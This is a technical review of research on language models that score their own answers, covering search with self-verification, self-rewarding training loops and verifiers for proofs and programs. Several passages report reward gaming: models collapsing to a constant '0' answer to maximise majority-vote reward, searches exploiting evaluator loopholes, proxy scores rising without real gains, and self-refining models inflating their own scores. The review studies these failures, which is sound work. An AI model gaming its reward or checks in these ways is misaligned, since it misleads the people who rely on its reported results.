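A common argument against self-scoring is that it adds no outside information. Huang and colleagues relate this to the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. A self-scored search uses only the question, the model's weights and random numbers, so its result cannot contain more information about the right answer than they do.

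This sets a firm limit for some questions. Sampling and self-checking cannot reveal last week's lottery numbers if neither the question nor the weights contain any trace of them. But a sudoku already determines its own solution, as does a request to factorise 8,633, so the difficulty is computing the answer. A model may guess the factors 89 and 97 only once in a hundred attempts, but it can confirm them with one multiplication.

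Self-scored search therefore has a limit, but that limit can be higher than the accuracy of a single answer. The model can gain from search as long as it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. If its way of judging stays fixed, more samples bring the result closer to the precision ceiling and then stop helping. A better checking procedure can raise the ceiling without any outside information.

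Self-scoring can sometimes help with factual questions too. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and tested them repeatedly during training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with further training. This could reconcile the result with that of Song and colleagues, since a set of questions may contain few facts that a model can recognise but not yet produce.

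Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, the precision ceiling would be 87%. The real ceiling is probably lower, because the wrong scores in the test came from the researchers, and a model may be more likely to accept wrong answers it generated itself. The researchers did not test best-of-N.

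### When a larger pool makes judging easier

Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that self-judgement can keep improving after voting has levelled off. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and then check each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a verdict. Each solution's score was its share of favourable verdicts. If the top three solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

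| Benchmark | One solution | Vote of 200 | Vote of 1,000 | Self-judgement of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 73 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

Part of the improvement came from coverage, since larger pools contained a correct solution more often. To isolate the effect on judgement, Zhao and colleagues looked only at problems that had at least one correct solution and that voting did not already solve. Accuracy on these problems rose with more candidates, even though a larger pool gives a judge more chances to choose a wrong one.

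Correct solutions differ in how clearly and completely they justify their steps, so a larger pool is more likely to include one that is easy to verify. This effect is called *implicit scaling*. It agrees with best-of-N theory, in which accuracy keeps rising if the highest scores are also the most reliable. The search still has a limit, but it may lie well beyond 200 solutions.

The AIME problem with one correct solution in 200 shows why repeated checks mattered. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks. Solutions with the answer 6 passed 76%, and those with the most common answer, 1, passed no more than 36%. If the model accepted every solution at the rate listed for its answer, checking each solution once would leave about 76 accepted, only one of them correct. A random choice among those would be right about 1% of the time. Averaging many checks separated the few solutions with high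 pass rates from the rest, and the one with the highest rate was correct.

The checking method also affected the results. In a separate test on 120 solutions to six older AIME problems, the full procedure rejected 7% of correct solutions and accepted 7% of wrong ones. Without the instruction to rewrite the solution first, these rates rose to 11% and 12%. On MATH, self-judgement without the final pairwise comparisons solved 457 problems, slightly fewer than voting.

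These results come from single runs, and the AIME set has only 15 problems, so the difference between four and eight solved is uncertain. The larger gain on LiveBench Reasoning is more convincing. Each AIME problem cost an estimated $650 at the time, because 200 solutions with 50 checks each required about 130 million tokens. The method also missed some correct solutions. On AIME, 11 of the 15 problems had at least one solution with the right answer in the pool, but self-judgement solved only eight.

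### Tree search guided by the model's own scores

Tree search can use the model's own judgement at every stage instead of a process reward model. *SeRTS* (Hu, Zong and colleagues, 2024) does this to find medical papers that help answer a question. A language model proposes a search query, a standard search tool retrieves documents, and the same model rates them from 0 to 5 and suggests improvements. Monte Carlo tree search uses the ratings to decide which line of queries to develop next.

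They report results after 6 and 12 rounds of search. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the search found at least one relevant document, and F1 combines the share of retrieved documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents retrieved:

| Model | Hit rate, 6 → 12 rounds | F1, 6 → 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92.2% → 94.4% | 55.1 → 54.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 83.3% → 85.6% | 47.6 → 49.4 |

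A single search without a language model had a hit rate of 83.0% and an F1 of 45.9. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, most of the gain came in the first six rounds, and F1 then fell slightly. But two budgets are too few to show a plateau, and for Llama2-7B hit rate and F1 were both still rising.

In *SELT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a self-scored tree search on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The search sorts its answers into at most five groups by wording and takes the highest-scoring answer from each. The model then chooses among these and the answer at the end of the best path in the tree. With the full method working sentence by sentence, accuracy was 50% in mathematics, 80% in physics and 64% in chemistry, compared with 49%, 72% and 61% for one ordinary answer with step-by-step reasoning.

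In mathematics, the groups included the correct answer 76% of the time, but so would five random guesses at a question with four options. The coverage figure may therefore be weak evidence of what the model knew, though it seems to suggest that poor selection lowered accuracy by 26 points. Wu and colleagues used 100 search steps throughout, so we cannot tell from their results whether accuracy levels off.

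Xie and colleagues used tree search mainly to collect training examples, but they also measured how well their model, based on Mistral-7B, could tell right answers from wrong ones. Without a reference answer in the prompt, the model scored a correct answer above a wrong one 62% of the time on GSM8K, 56% on a set of science questions and 48% on MATH. Guessing would give 50%. With a reference answer, the figures rose to 75%, 65% and 77%. Without one, the model's scores would have given a tree search on MATH almost no guidance.

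None of these three papers shows a plateau in self-scored tree search. The clearest related evidence comes from beam search. Dalal and colleagues found that using the generator's own confidence to guide a wider beam did not change accuracy for one model and lowered it for two others.

### Blind spots and other model families

A model may repeat its own mistake when it checks a solution, as it may when it writes tests. The models that Song and colleagues tested gave their own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. If a wrong answer and a right one both receive the top score, generating more candidates cannot help the model choose between them.

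Davidson and colleagues created this kind of blind spot by training models on a fact and then on a changed version of it. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to check the two answers, they often accepted both. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of the blind spot. When asked about a song's place in the weekly charts, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the place a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

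A verifier from another model family might avoid some of these shared mistakes. On questions about stock-market closing prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict. That still leaves many errors that only one of them makes. If each model were wrong on 10% of questions and both were wrong on 2%, which is twice the chance rate, the second would be right on 80% of the questions the first got wrong.

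Results on reasoning problems are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues built a test from cases left unsolved in their experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. GPT-4o identified the correct solution 43% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had extra training in reasoning, reached 85%. The researchers picked the cases by hand and used simple prompts, so the test probably understates what the other two models could do with a careful checking procedure. Even so, switching to another model family was not enough to catch these mistakes without stronger reasoning.

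The verifier's strength also mattered within a model family. When Zhao and colleagues had the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash check solutions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the search solved 84 of the 140 LiveBench Reasoning problems, compared with 97 when Pro checked its own. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with larger verifiers and shrank with larger generators, whose remaining errors were harder to detect. A fair test of whether self-verification is worse than verification by another family would therefore need two equally strong verifiers judging the same answers, and none of these experiments included that comparison.

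## What happens when self-scored answers are used for further training?

In a self-training loop, a model samples several answers to each question and scores them, is trained to make the high-scoring answers more likely, and then repeats the process. A search with fixed weights can only choose among answers the model already gives, and its scorer stays the same. In the loop, training changes both the generator and the scorer because they are the same model. A better model may score answers more accurately and so produce better training data, but scoring errors can also carry over into the next model's scores.

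The generation-verification gap, the accuracy gained by filtering a model's answers with its own judgements, measures how much there is to learn in each round. Song and colleagues write the change in accuracy from one round to the next as

$$\text{gain}\ge\text{gap}-\text{training error},$$

where the training error is how far the new model falls short of the filtered answers. Once the gap reaches zero, the loop has no assured gain left.

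### The first self-rewarding language model

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this form of the loop. The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the model in training wrote four answers and rated each one from 0 to 5, averaging three ratings. The researchers paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer of a pair more likely relative to the worse one.

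| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The paper counts three iterations, but model 1 had only the initial training, so the results cover two rounds of self-rewarding. Most of the model's improvement as a judge came from the initial examples, which raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two rounds added three points. The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training.

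Answers became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds, and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the win rates may overstate the improvement. But when the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, they also favored the later models. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off in practice. They left open how many rounds would help, whether other models would behave the same way, whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring, and how the loop would affect safety.

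### Self-rewarding compared with training on known answers

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, compared three loops over two rounds, using mainly mathematics questions for training. Self-Rewarding relied on the model's own judgements. ReST-EM kept solutions whose final answer matched the known one. Their own method, ReST-MCTS, also checked final answers, but it found solutions by tree search with a process reward model, which it retrained in each round. The table gives average accuracy on MATH, the science set GPQA-Diamond and the Chinese exam set CEval-Hard after the first and second rounds:

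| Model | Before training | Self-Rewarding | ReST-EM | ReST-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 27.4% → 27.7% | 26.2% → 26.8% | 27.5% → 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 22.3% | 24.4% → 25.2% | 23.5% → 24.2% | 24.8% → 26.5% |
| SciGLM-6B | 33.6% | 32.0% → 33.6% | 32.9% → 33.3% | 33.8% → 35.9% |

(The paper prints 17.2% for the first ReST-EM average with Llama, but the three scores behind it average 26.2%.)

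ReST-MCTS scored higher than Self-Rewarding in every round and finished 1.3 to 2.3 points ahead. The tree search and its reward model probably made the difference, since ReST-EM also had access to known answers but finished slightly behind Self-Rewarding with all three models. But GPQA-Diamond and CEval-Hard each have fewer than 200 questions, so a lead of a point or two comes from very few answers. The averages also hide a decline in math, the subject the models trained on most. Mistral's accuracy on MATH fell from 29.3% to 23.9% with Self-Rewarding and to 24.4% with ReST-MCTS.

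### Why the gains run out

Two rounds are too few to show where repeated self-training levels off. Song and colleagues ran more rounds on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, a model reasoned about its own answers, judged each one right or wrong, and trained on those it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the largest model as for the smallest. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers without reasoning first, the gap fell that far in a single round. It levelled off in the same way on MATH.

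The answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, coverage rose when the models sampled few answers but fell when they sampled many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models gave low scores to rare correct answers, so training removed those answers.

A simple model reproduces both results. Suppose a generator is right half the time on every question. On 70% of questions, it accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones, and on the other 30% it accepts wrong answers three times as often as right ones. If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly and the judgements stay the same, the odds of a right answer triple in each round on the 70% and fall to a third on the 30%:

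| Rounds completed | Accuracy | Gap | Coverage with 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 points | 99.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 6 points | 98% |
| 2 | 66% | 2.6 points | 90% |
| 3 | 69% | 0.9 points | 79% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 0 points | 70% |

A model trained further on self-scored answers ends up always right on some questions and always wrong on the others. Filtering its answers then changes nothing, and a later search with a better verifier has fewer correct answers to find.

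### Majority vote as a training reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among a model's own answers as the reward. The model writes 32 answers to each question, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model writes the answers for the next vote.

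Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on self-scored answers to MATH or past AIME problems matched the best results of training on true answers, as measured on three other sets of competition problems. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy initially rose just as fast, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at 75% of the final accuracy reached by training on true answers, and then fell sharply. Accuracy collapsed similarly when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data.

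As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's output moved far from the original model's. The model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earns the maximum reward because the reward depends only on whether the answers agree. Voting can't produce this failure if the model's weights are fixed.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority-vote training on science questions helped Qwen2.5-3B at first, but its accuracy collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave "0" as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered "0". All the sampled answers agreed, so both received full reward. They report that the model gave this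 answer whatever the question. The model could still solve both problems, but its final answers no longer depended on its reasoning.

In experiments with standard models, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical training, kept its gains from majority vote. Rewarding confidence instead of agreement led to collapse in every setting. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did learn from majority vote if it first trained on worked reasoning, and it learned more if it had also trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect.

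### How a plateau differs from a collapse

The reinforcement learning update subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward. If a share v of the answers agree with the majority, the difference is 1 − v for those answers and −v for the rest. With 75% agreement, these are 0.25 and −0.75. With complete agreement, every difference is zero and the question has no further effect on training.

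In a plateau, the model's answers to each question converge separately, on a right answer for some questions and a wrong one for others. The reward then provides no further training signal. In a collapse, the model finds a single answer it can give to every question, and training reinforces that answer even though accuracy falls. The reward ends near its maximum in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the model on some questions with known answers, or at least reading its outputs.

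Shafayat and colleagues observed a plateau when they trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without using the answers. The model came to give the same answer each time it attempted nearly any given problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suspect that, with so few problems, its answers agreed before it could learn to ignore the question. A large training set keeps supplying questions on which the answers still differ, so training continues to push the model toward agreement. Training on the test problems raised accuracy only slightly above that of a majority vote by the original model.

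### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that an idealised loop can converge even from a poor start. The reward for each answer the model generates is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If a round achieves its training objective exactly, it raises each answer's probability to a fixed power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1.

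A single round of training on self-scored answers may need very many samples if even the model's most probable answers are rare, as Huang and colleagues showed for sharpening. Over several rounds, the starting model's influence shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal result of a round. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the most probable answer keeps some minimum probability and a clear lead over the next one. These assumptions already rule out some kinds of instability.

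The guarantee concerns the model's confidence, because the theory defines the "optimal" answer as the most probable one. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 40%, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. If each round squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, then after five rounds the first wrong answer reaches 98.6% and the right answer falls to 1.4%. The loop has converged as the theory predicts, so the theory does not conflict with the plateaus and collapses in the experiments. It does not directly cover the loop of Yuan and colleagues, in which the model's written ratings can favor a less probable answer.

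### Why wrong votes can still give the right update

Self-training can nevertheless do more than make a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, the same answers would have won the votes and the accuracy would not have risen.

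The proposed explanation is that all questions share the model's weights. Each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction. A hundred changes of equal size in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times the size of one, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way.

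For a very large batch, the part of the error that turns the update away from the true-answer update has a relative size of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong vote, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and the true-answer changes, respectively. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how much the errors and the true-answer changes, respectively, point in a common direction across questions. If $\rho_e$ is zero, the errors cancel out, however common they are.

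Wilson and colleagues computed one update from majority-vote rewards and another from true rewards, using the same answers, for five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for the limited number of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction to within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards made the update smaller but did not change its direction. Reversing the same share systematically, by targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, eliminated the agreement.

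This result applies to one update at a time. Over complete training runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, training on true answers made votes on new questions more accurate, while majority-vote training mainly made single answers more reliable. The theory also allows for collapse, since answering "0" to everything is an error that all questions share. It does not explain how such an answer first becomes common enough to win votes.

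### Can a different scorer prevent collapse?

If collapse happens because the votes change along with the model, keeping them fixed should help. Shafayat and colleagues used one set of majority votes from the original model as labels throughout training. This greatly reduced the instability and reached similar accuracy to training with updated votes.

Accuracy did not collapse during three passes of training on self-scored answers to the easiest third of DAPO, and it came close to that of training on the full set with true answers. The easiest problems were selected without true answers, by how often the model's samples agreed. Where some true answers are available, another option is to stop training early. Checking accuracy on 1% of DAPO was enough to stop near the peak.

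Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested two ways to separate the votes from the model in training. One uses two wordings of each question and rewards answers to each wording for matching the majority answer to the other. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, writes the second wording. The other method takes votes from a "teacher", a copy of the model that changes slowly. At first, each step moves the teacher's weights 1% of the way towards the current model's, and by the end only 0.01%. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems:

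| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 14.3% |
| Both methods | 79.2% | 90.5% | 15.1% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 20.6% |

The slow teacher did much better than ordinary majority vote, but training on true answers was still clearly better on the two harder sets. Some of the gain on GSM8K probably came from learning the required answer format, because a model that solves 71% of MATH-500 should not do so poorly on grade-school problems.

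Training with ordinary majority vote collapsed on both MATH and DAPO. In one example, the model correctly calculated 142 and then answered "0", just as Qwen2.5-3B had done. A large batch is not enough to prevent collapse, since each update used 128 questions, more than the few dozen at which Wilson and colleagues found that the shared signal begins to dominate in Qwen3-4B-Base. The slow teacher kept training stable on both datasets, while rephrasing did so only on MATH.

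Updating the teacher slowly also helped. With Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO, keeping it fixed instead lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.0% on MATH-500 and from 94.0% to 88.4% on GSM8K. The slowly updated teacher's votes became more accurate during training, while the fixed teacher's hardly did.

Both methods make the shortcut harder to establish, but neither removes the reward for it. A model that answers "0" to both wordings of a question still gets full reward, and a slow teacher would eventually copy a model that kept answering "0". The training runs lasted up to about 300 steps, so they show that a slow teacher can delay collapse at least that long, but not that it prevents collapse permanently.

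## When do further search iterations keep helping?

A search can keep improving for a long time if its feedback still separates better answers from worse ones as the answers change. In self-training loops, the feedback often stops doing this because the model that produces it changes along with the answers. Other long searches get their feedback from a proof checker, a scoring program, a learned judge or a verifier trained on expert assessments, and they behave very differently.

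### Exact checkers and formal proofs

A correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so its precision ceiling is 100%. If each attempt yields a correct proof with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct proof with probability t, the chance of success after N attempts is

$$1-(1-tp)^N.$$

A checker can reject a correct proof because a step is too brief for it to follow or because the check runs out of time. If it rejects half of the correct proofs this way, the search needs about twice as many attempts but can eventually solve the same problems, except those for which the checker rejects every correct proof the generator can write.

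AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points. They took much longer than human contestants are allowed.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaProof on the finite-field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. A separate program search had found a small set in three dimensions, and the reasoning model Deep Think had written a proof of its size. AlphaProof fully formalized this proof in Lean. It could do so only because the argument was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the proof needed.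 In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

A larger risk is that the formal statement may differ from the intended theorem. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one, so a careless translation can turn a hard claim into an easy one. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. More attempts do not reduce this risk, because the checker tests all of them against the same statement. A long search may increase it, since an accidental shortcut is often easier to find than the intended proof. Someone still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

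### Program search with a programmed evaluator

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator written by the user runs and scores the new programs. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for an improvement on the best mathematical object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches through millions of candidates.

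Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. On one problem, an inequality about functions, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the best published bound much sooner than runs with 2 threads, but used more language-model calls in total. A cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, yet could beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions, so more rounds could not fully replace a better generator.

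Another experiment with Nikodym sets shows that a search can level off even when its score is accurate. The task was to leave as many points as possible out of a plane of q² points while meeting a geometric condition. At first AlphaEvolve left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The researchers then reran it with the hint that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible. It immediately found sets that left out roughly that many, and later matched the known result. The evaluator was the same in both runs, so the first search had leveled off because it wasn't generating better sets.

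An accurate score can also guide a search poorly. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, counting the touching pairs would give no credit for a near miss. A score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

Some searches found loopholes in the evaluator instead of solutions, sometimes because it tested a condition only at selected points when the condition should hold everywhere, or because it relied on answers from a cheap, unreliable language model. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the proposed programs can take any form once the evaluator is correct, but mathematicians must make sure that the score reflects the mathematics they care about.

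Loopholes can be very common in software optimization. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by researchers at Weco AI, in which agents repeatedly rewrote code to raise a proxy score. In 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench, which tests speeding up GPU programs, the proxy score improved but performance on the real task did not. The same happened in 46.8% of optimizations on ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design. These rates depend on how closely each proxy score tracks the real goal, so they do not carry over to mathematical problems where the evaluator computes the desired quantity directly.

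### Learned judges and repeated revision

When no program can compute quality, a language model often supplies the score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays five times each. The same model revised and scored the essays. Human raters scored every version using the same written criteria, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

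With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving after one revision or later declined. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores were rising again towards the end.

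A second copy of the judge, given each essay without the earlier exchange, produced scores close to the human ones. The first judge's inflated scores therefore seem to have depended largely on the conversation it shared with the author. Pan and colleagues suspect that author and judge had the same flaws in assessing writing, but if the essays had exploited a fixed flaw in the model, the second copy should have overrated them too. The gap between judge and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. Judging each version without the earlier exchange is an easy precaution, although the evidence for it comes from 23 essays and two old models.

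How a reward model is trained also matters. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared three scorers for agents that shop online, play text games and use software tools. For the *explicit* reward model, they ran tree searches on training tasks and trained a network to predict the average eventual reward from each point. The *implicit* reward model learned only from the results of complete attempts. It scores a step by how much this training raised or lowered the model's probability of taking it. The third was an LLM judge without special training.

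With five candidates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the explicit model averaged 61.5 over nine tasks, the implicit model 54.7 and the judge 52.1, compared with 52.7 for a single answer from greedy decoding. When Xia and colleagues increased the number of candidates on a set of planning puzzles, results kept rising with the explicit model and eventually fell with the implicit one. Results improved little with the judge, partly because the list of candidates became too long for its input.

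This comparison covers only one task, the planning puzzles, and search started poorly there. In the main results, the explicit model with five candidates scored 33.3, compared with 37.7 for one greedy answer. Some of the later rise may only have made up for what random sampling had lost.

The averages also obscure a large drop on one task. With Qwen2.5-14B as the generator, the explicit model raised the overall score from 52.1 to 59.3, but the score on questions that require looking things up with tools fell from 80.0 to 48.3. The explicit model had been trained only on attempts by a Llama-3-8B model at three other tasks.

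### Verifiers trained on expert assessments

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Without such training, the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The researchers first had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, rewarding it for scores close to the mathematicians'. But the verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while citing errors that did not exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a "meta-verifier" on these ratings. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average rating of its analyses from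 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. About a quarter of the generator's reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own proof, so a flawed proof earned more reward if the generator pointed out the error. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers needed no new human scores for the verifier. They ran many analyses of each new proof and kept a reported error only if most meta-verifications confirmed it. This works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one.

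In the search, the final model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with 8 analyses, preferably ones that reported errors, and wrote a revision for every pair. The search ran for up to 16 rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

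Shao and colleagues did not report these contest scores for smaller searches, so the results don't show how much the extra rounds added. On 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024, average proof quality rose as they allowed the model more successive attempts, up to eight, but the model's own verifier scored those proofs.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured each round separately. Their system uses three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public release, one fine-tuned on proofs and assessments by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one trained with reinforcement learning. It writes 384 proofs in the first round and up to 192 revisions in each later round. Two of the versions each check every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 checks.

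The test covered 30 olympiad problems worth 210 points in total, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as graders. The table gives the total score of accepted proofs after each round. The last row also counts the highest-ranked proof for each problem that had no accepted proof.

| Round | All three versions | Best single version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 47 |
| 2 | 160 | 82 |
| 3 | 167 | 109 |
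| 4 | 167 | 137 |
| 6 | 167 | 151 |
| 8 | 167 | 152 |
| 8, with unaccepted proofs | 188 | 180 |

The combined system stopped improving after three rounds, while the single version was still improving in the sixth. The combined system also used more computation per round, so an equal number of rounds does not mean equal computation.

At IMO 2026 the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. It found all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes, and searching on until the 4.5-hour limit brought no improvement. The researchers let it continue, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes it found a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 of 7 points, while the earlier attempt had officially received 1. The improvement took another 610 million tokens, compared with 707 million to find all six submitted proofs. The solution to Problem 3 never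 improved. A search can therefore improve again after a long stretch without gains, but the next gain can take a lot of compute.

The strict acceptance rule rejects most correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues compared it with more lenient rules on 300 proofs, most of which the system had not accepted:

| Full-mark judgements required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
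| All 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 17 under the strict rule, but by less than 3 under the other two rules. The estimate of 17 is uncertain because it is based on only two wrong acceptances. A wrong acceptance can end the search on that problem, whereas a wrongly rejected proof usually keeps a high average score, goes into the next round for revision, and can still be chosen as the final answer.

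No voting rule could have caught the two wrong acceptances, because all 24 judgements from the three versions gave both proofs full marks. One proof had only a small formal gap, but the other depended on a false symmetry argument. The same limit appeared at the IMO, where the system's own checks and the three outside models both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, and so both estimated a score of about 32.

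Shao and colleagues began with mathematicians' scores, and the fine-tuned Nemotron learned from another model's proofs and assessments. Because both systems relied on this outside information, they don't show that a model can escape the plateau through its own judgement alone. They do show that a model can learn to use such information in its self-checks on new problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to verify its answers made those checks useful at answer time, with consistent gains when they supplemented a majority vote.

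### Practising on self-made problems

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) improved answers to a single programming problem without checking any answer to it. One copy of Qwen3-8B, the proposer, writes related practice problems. For each one, it writes a program first, then a matching problem statement and test inputs. Running the program produces the expected outputs. A second copy, the solver, learns to pass these tests through reinforcement learning, then attempts the original problem.

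The proposer's reward for a practice problem that the solver gets right in a share s of its attempts is

$$1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|.$$

The proposer's reward is 1 if half of the solver's attempts succeed and 0.2 if 90% do, so the proposer learns to write problems that the solver gets right about half the time.

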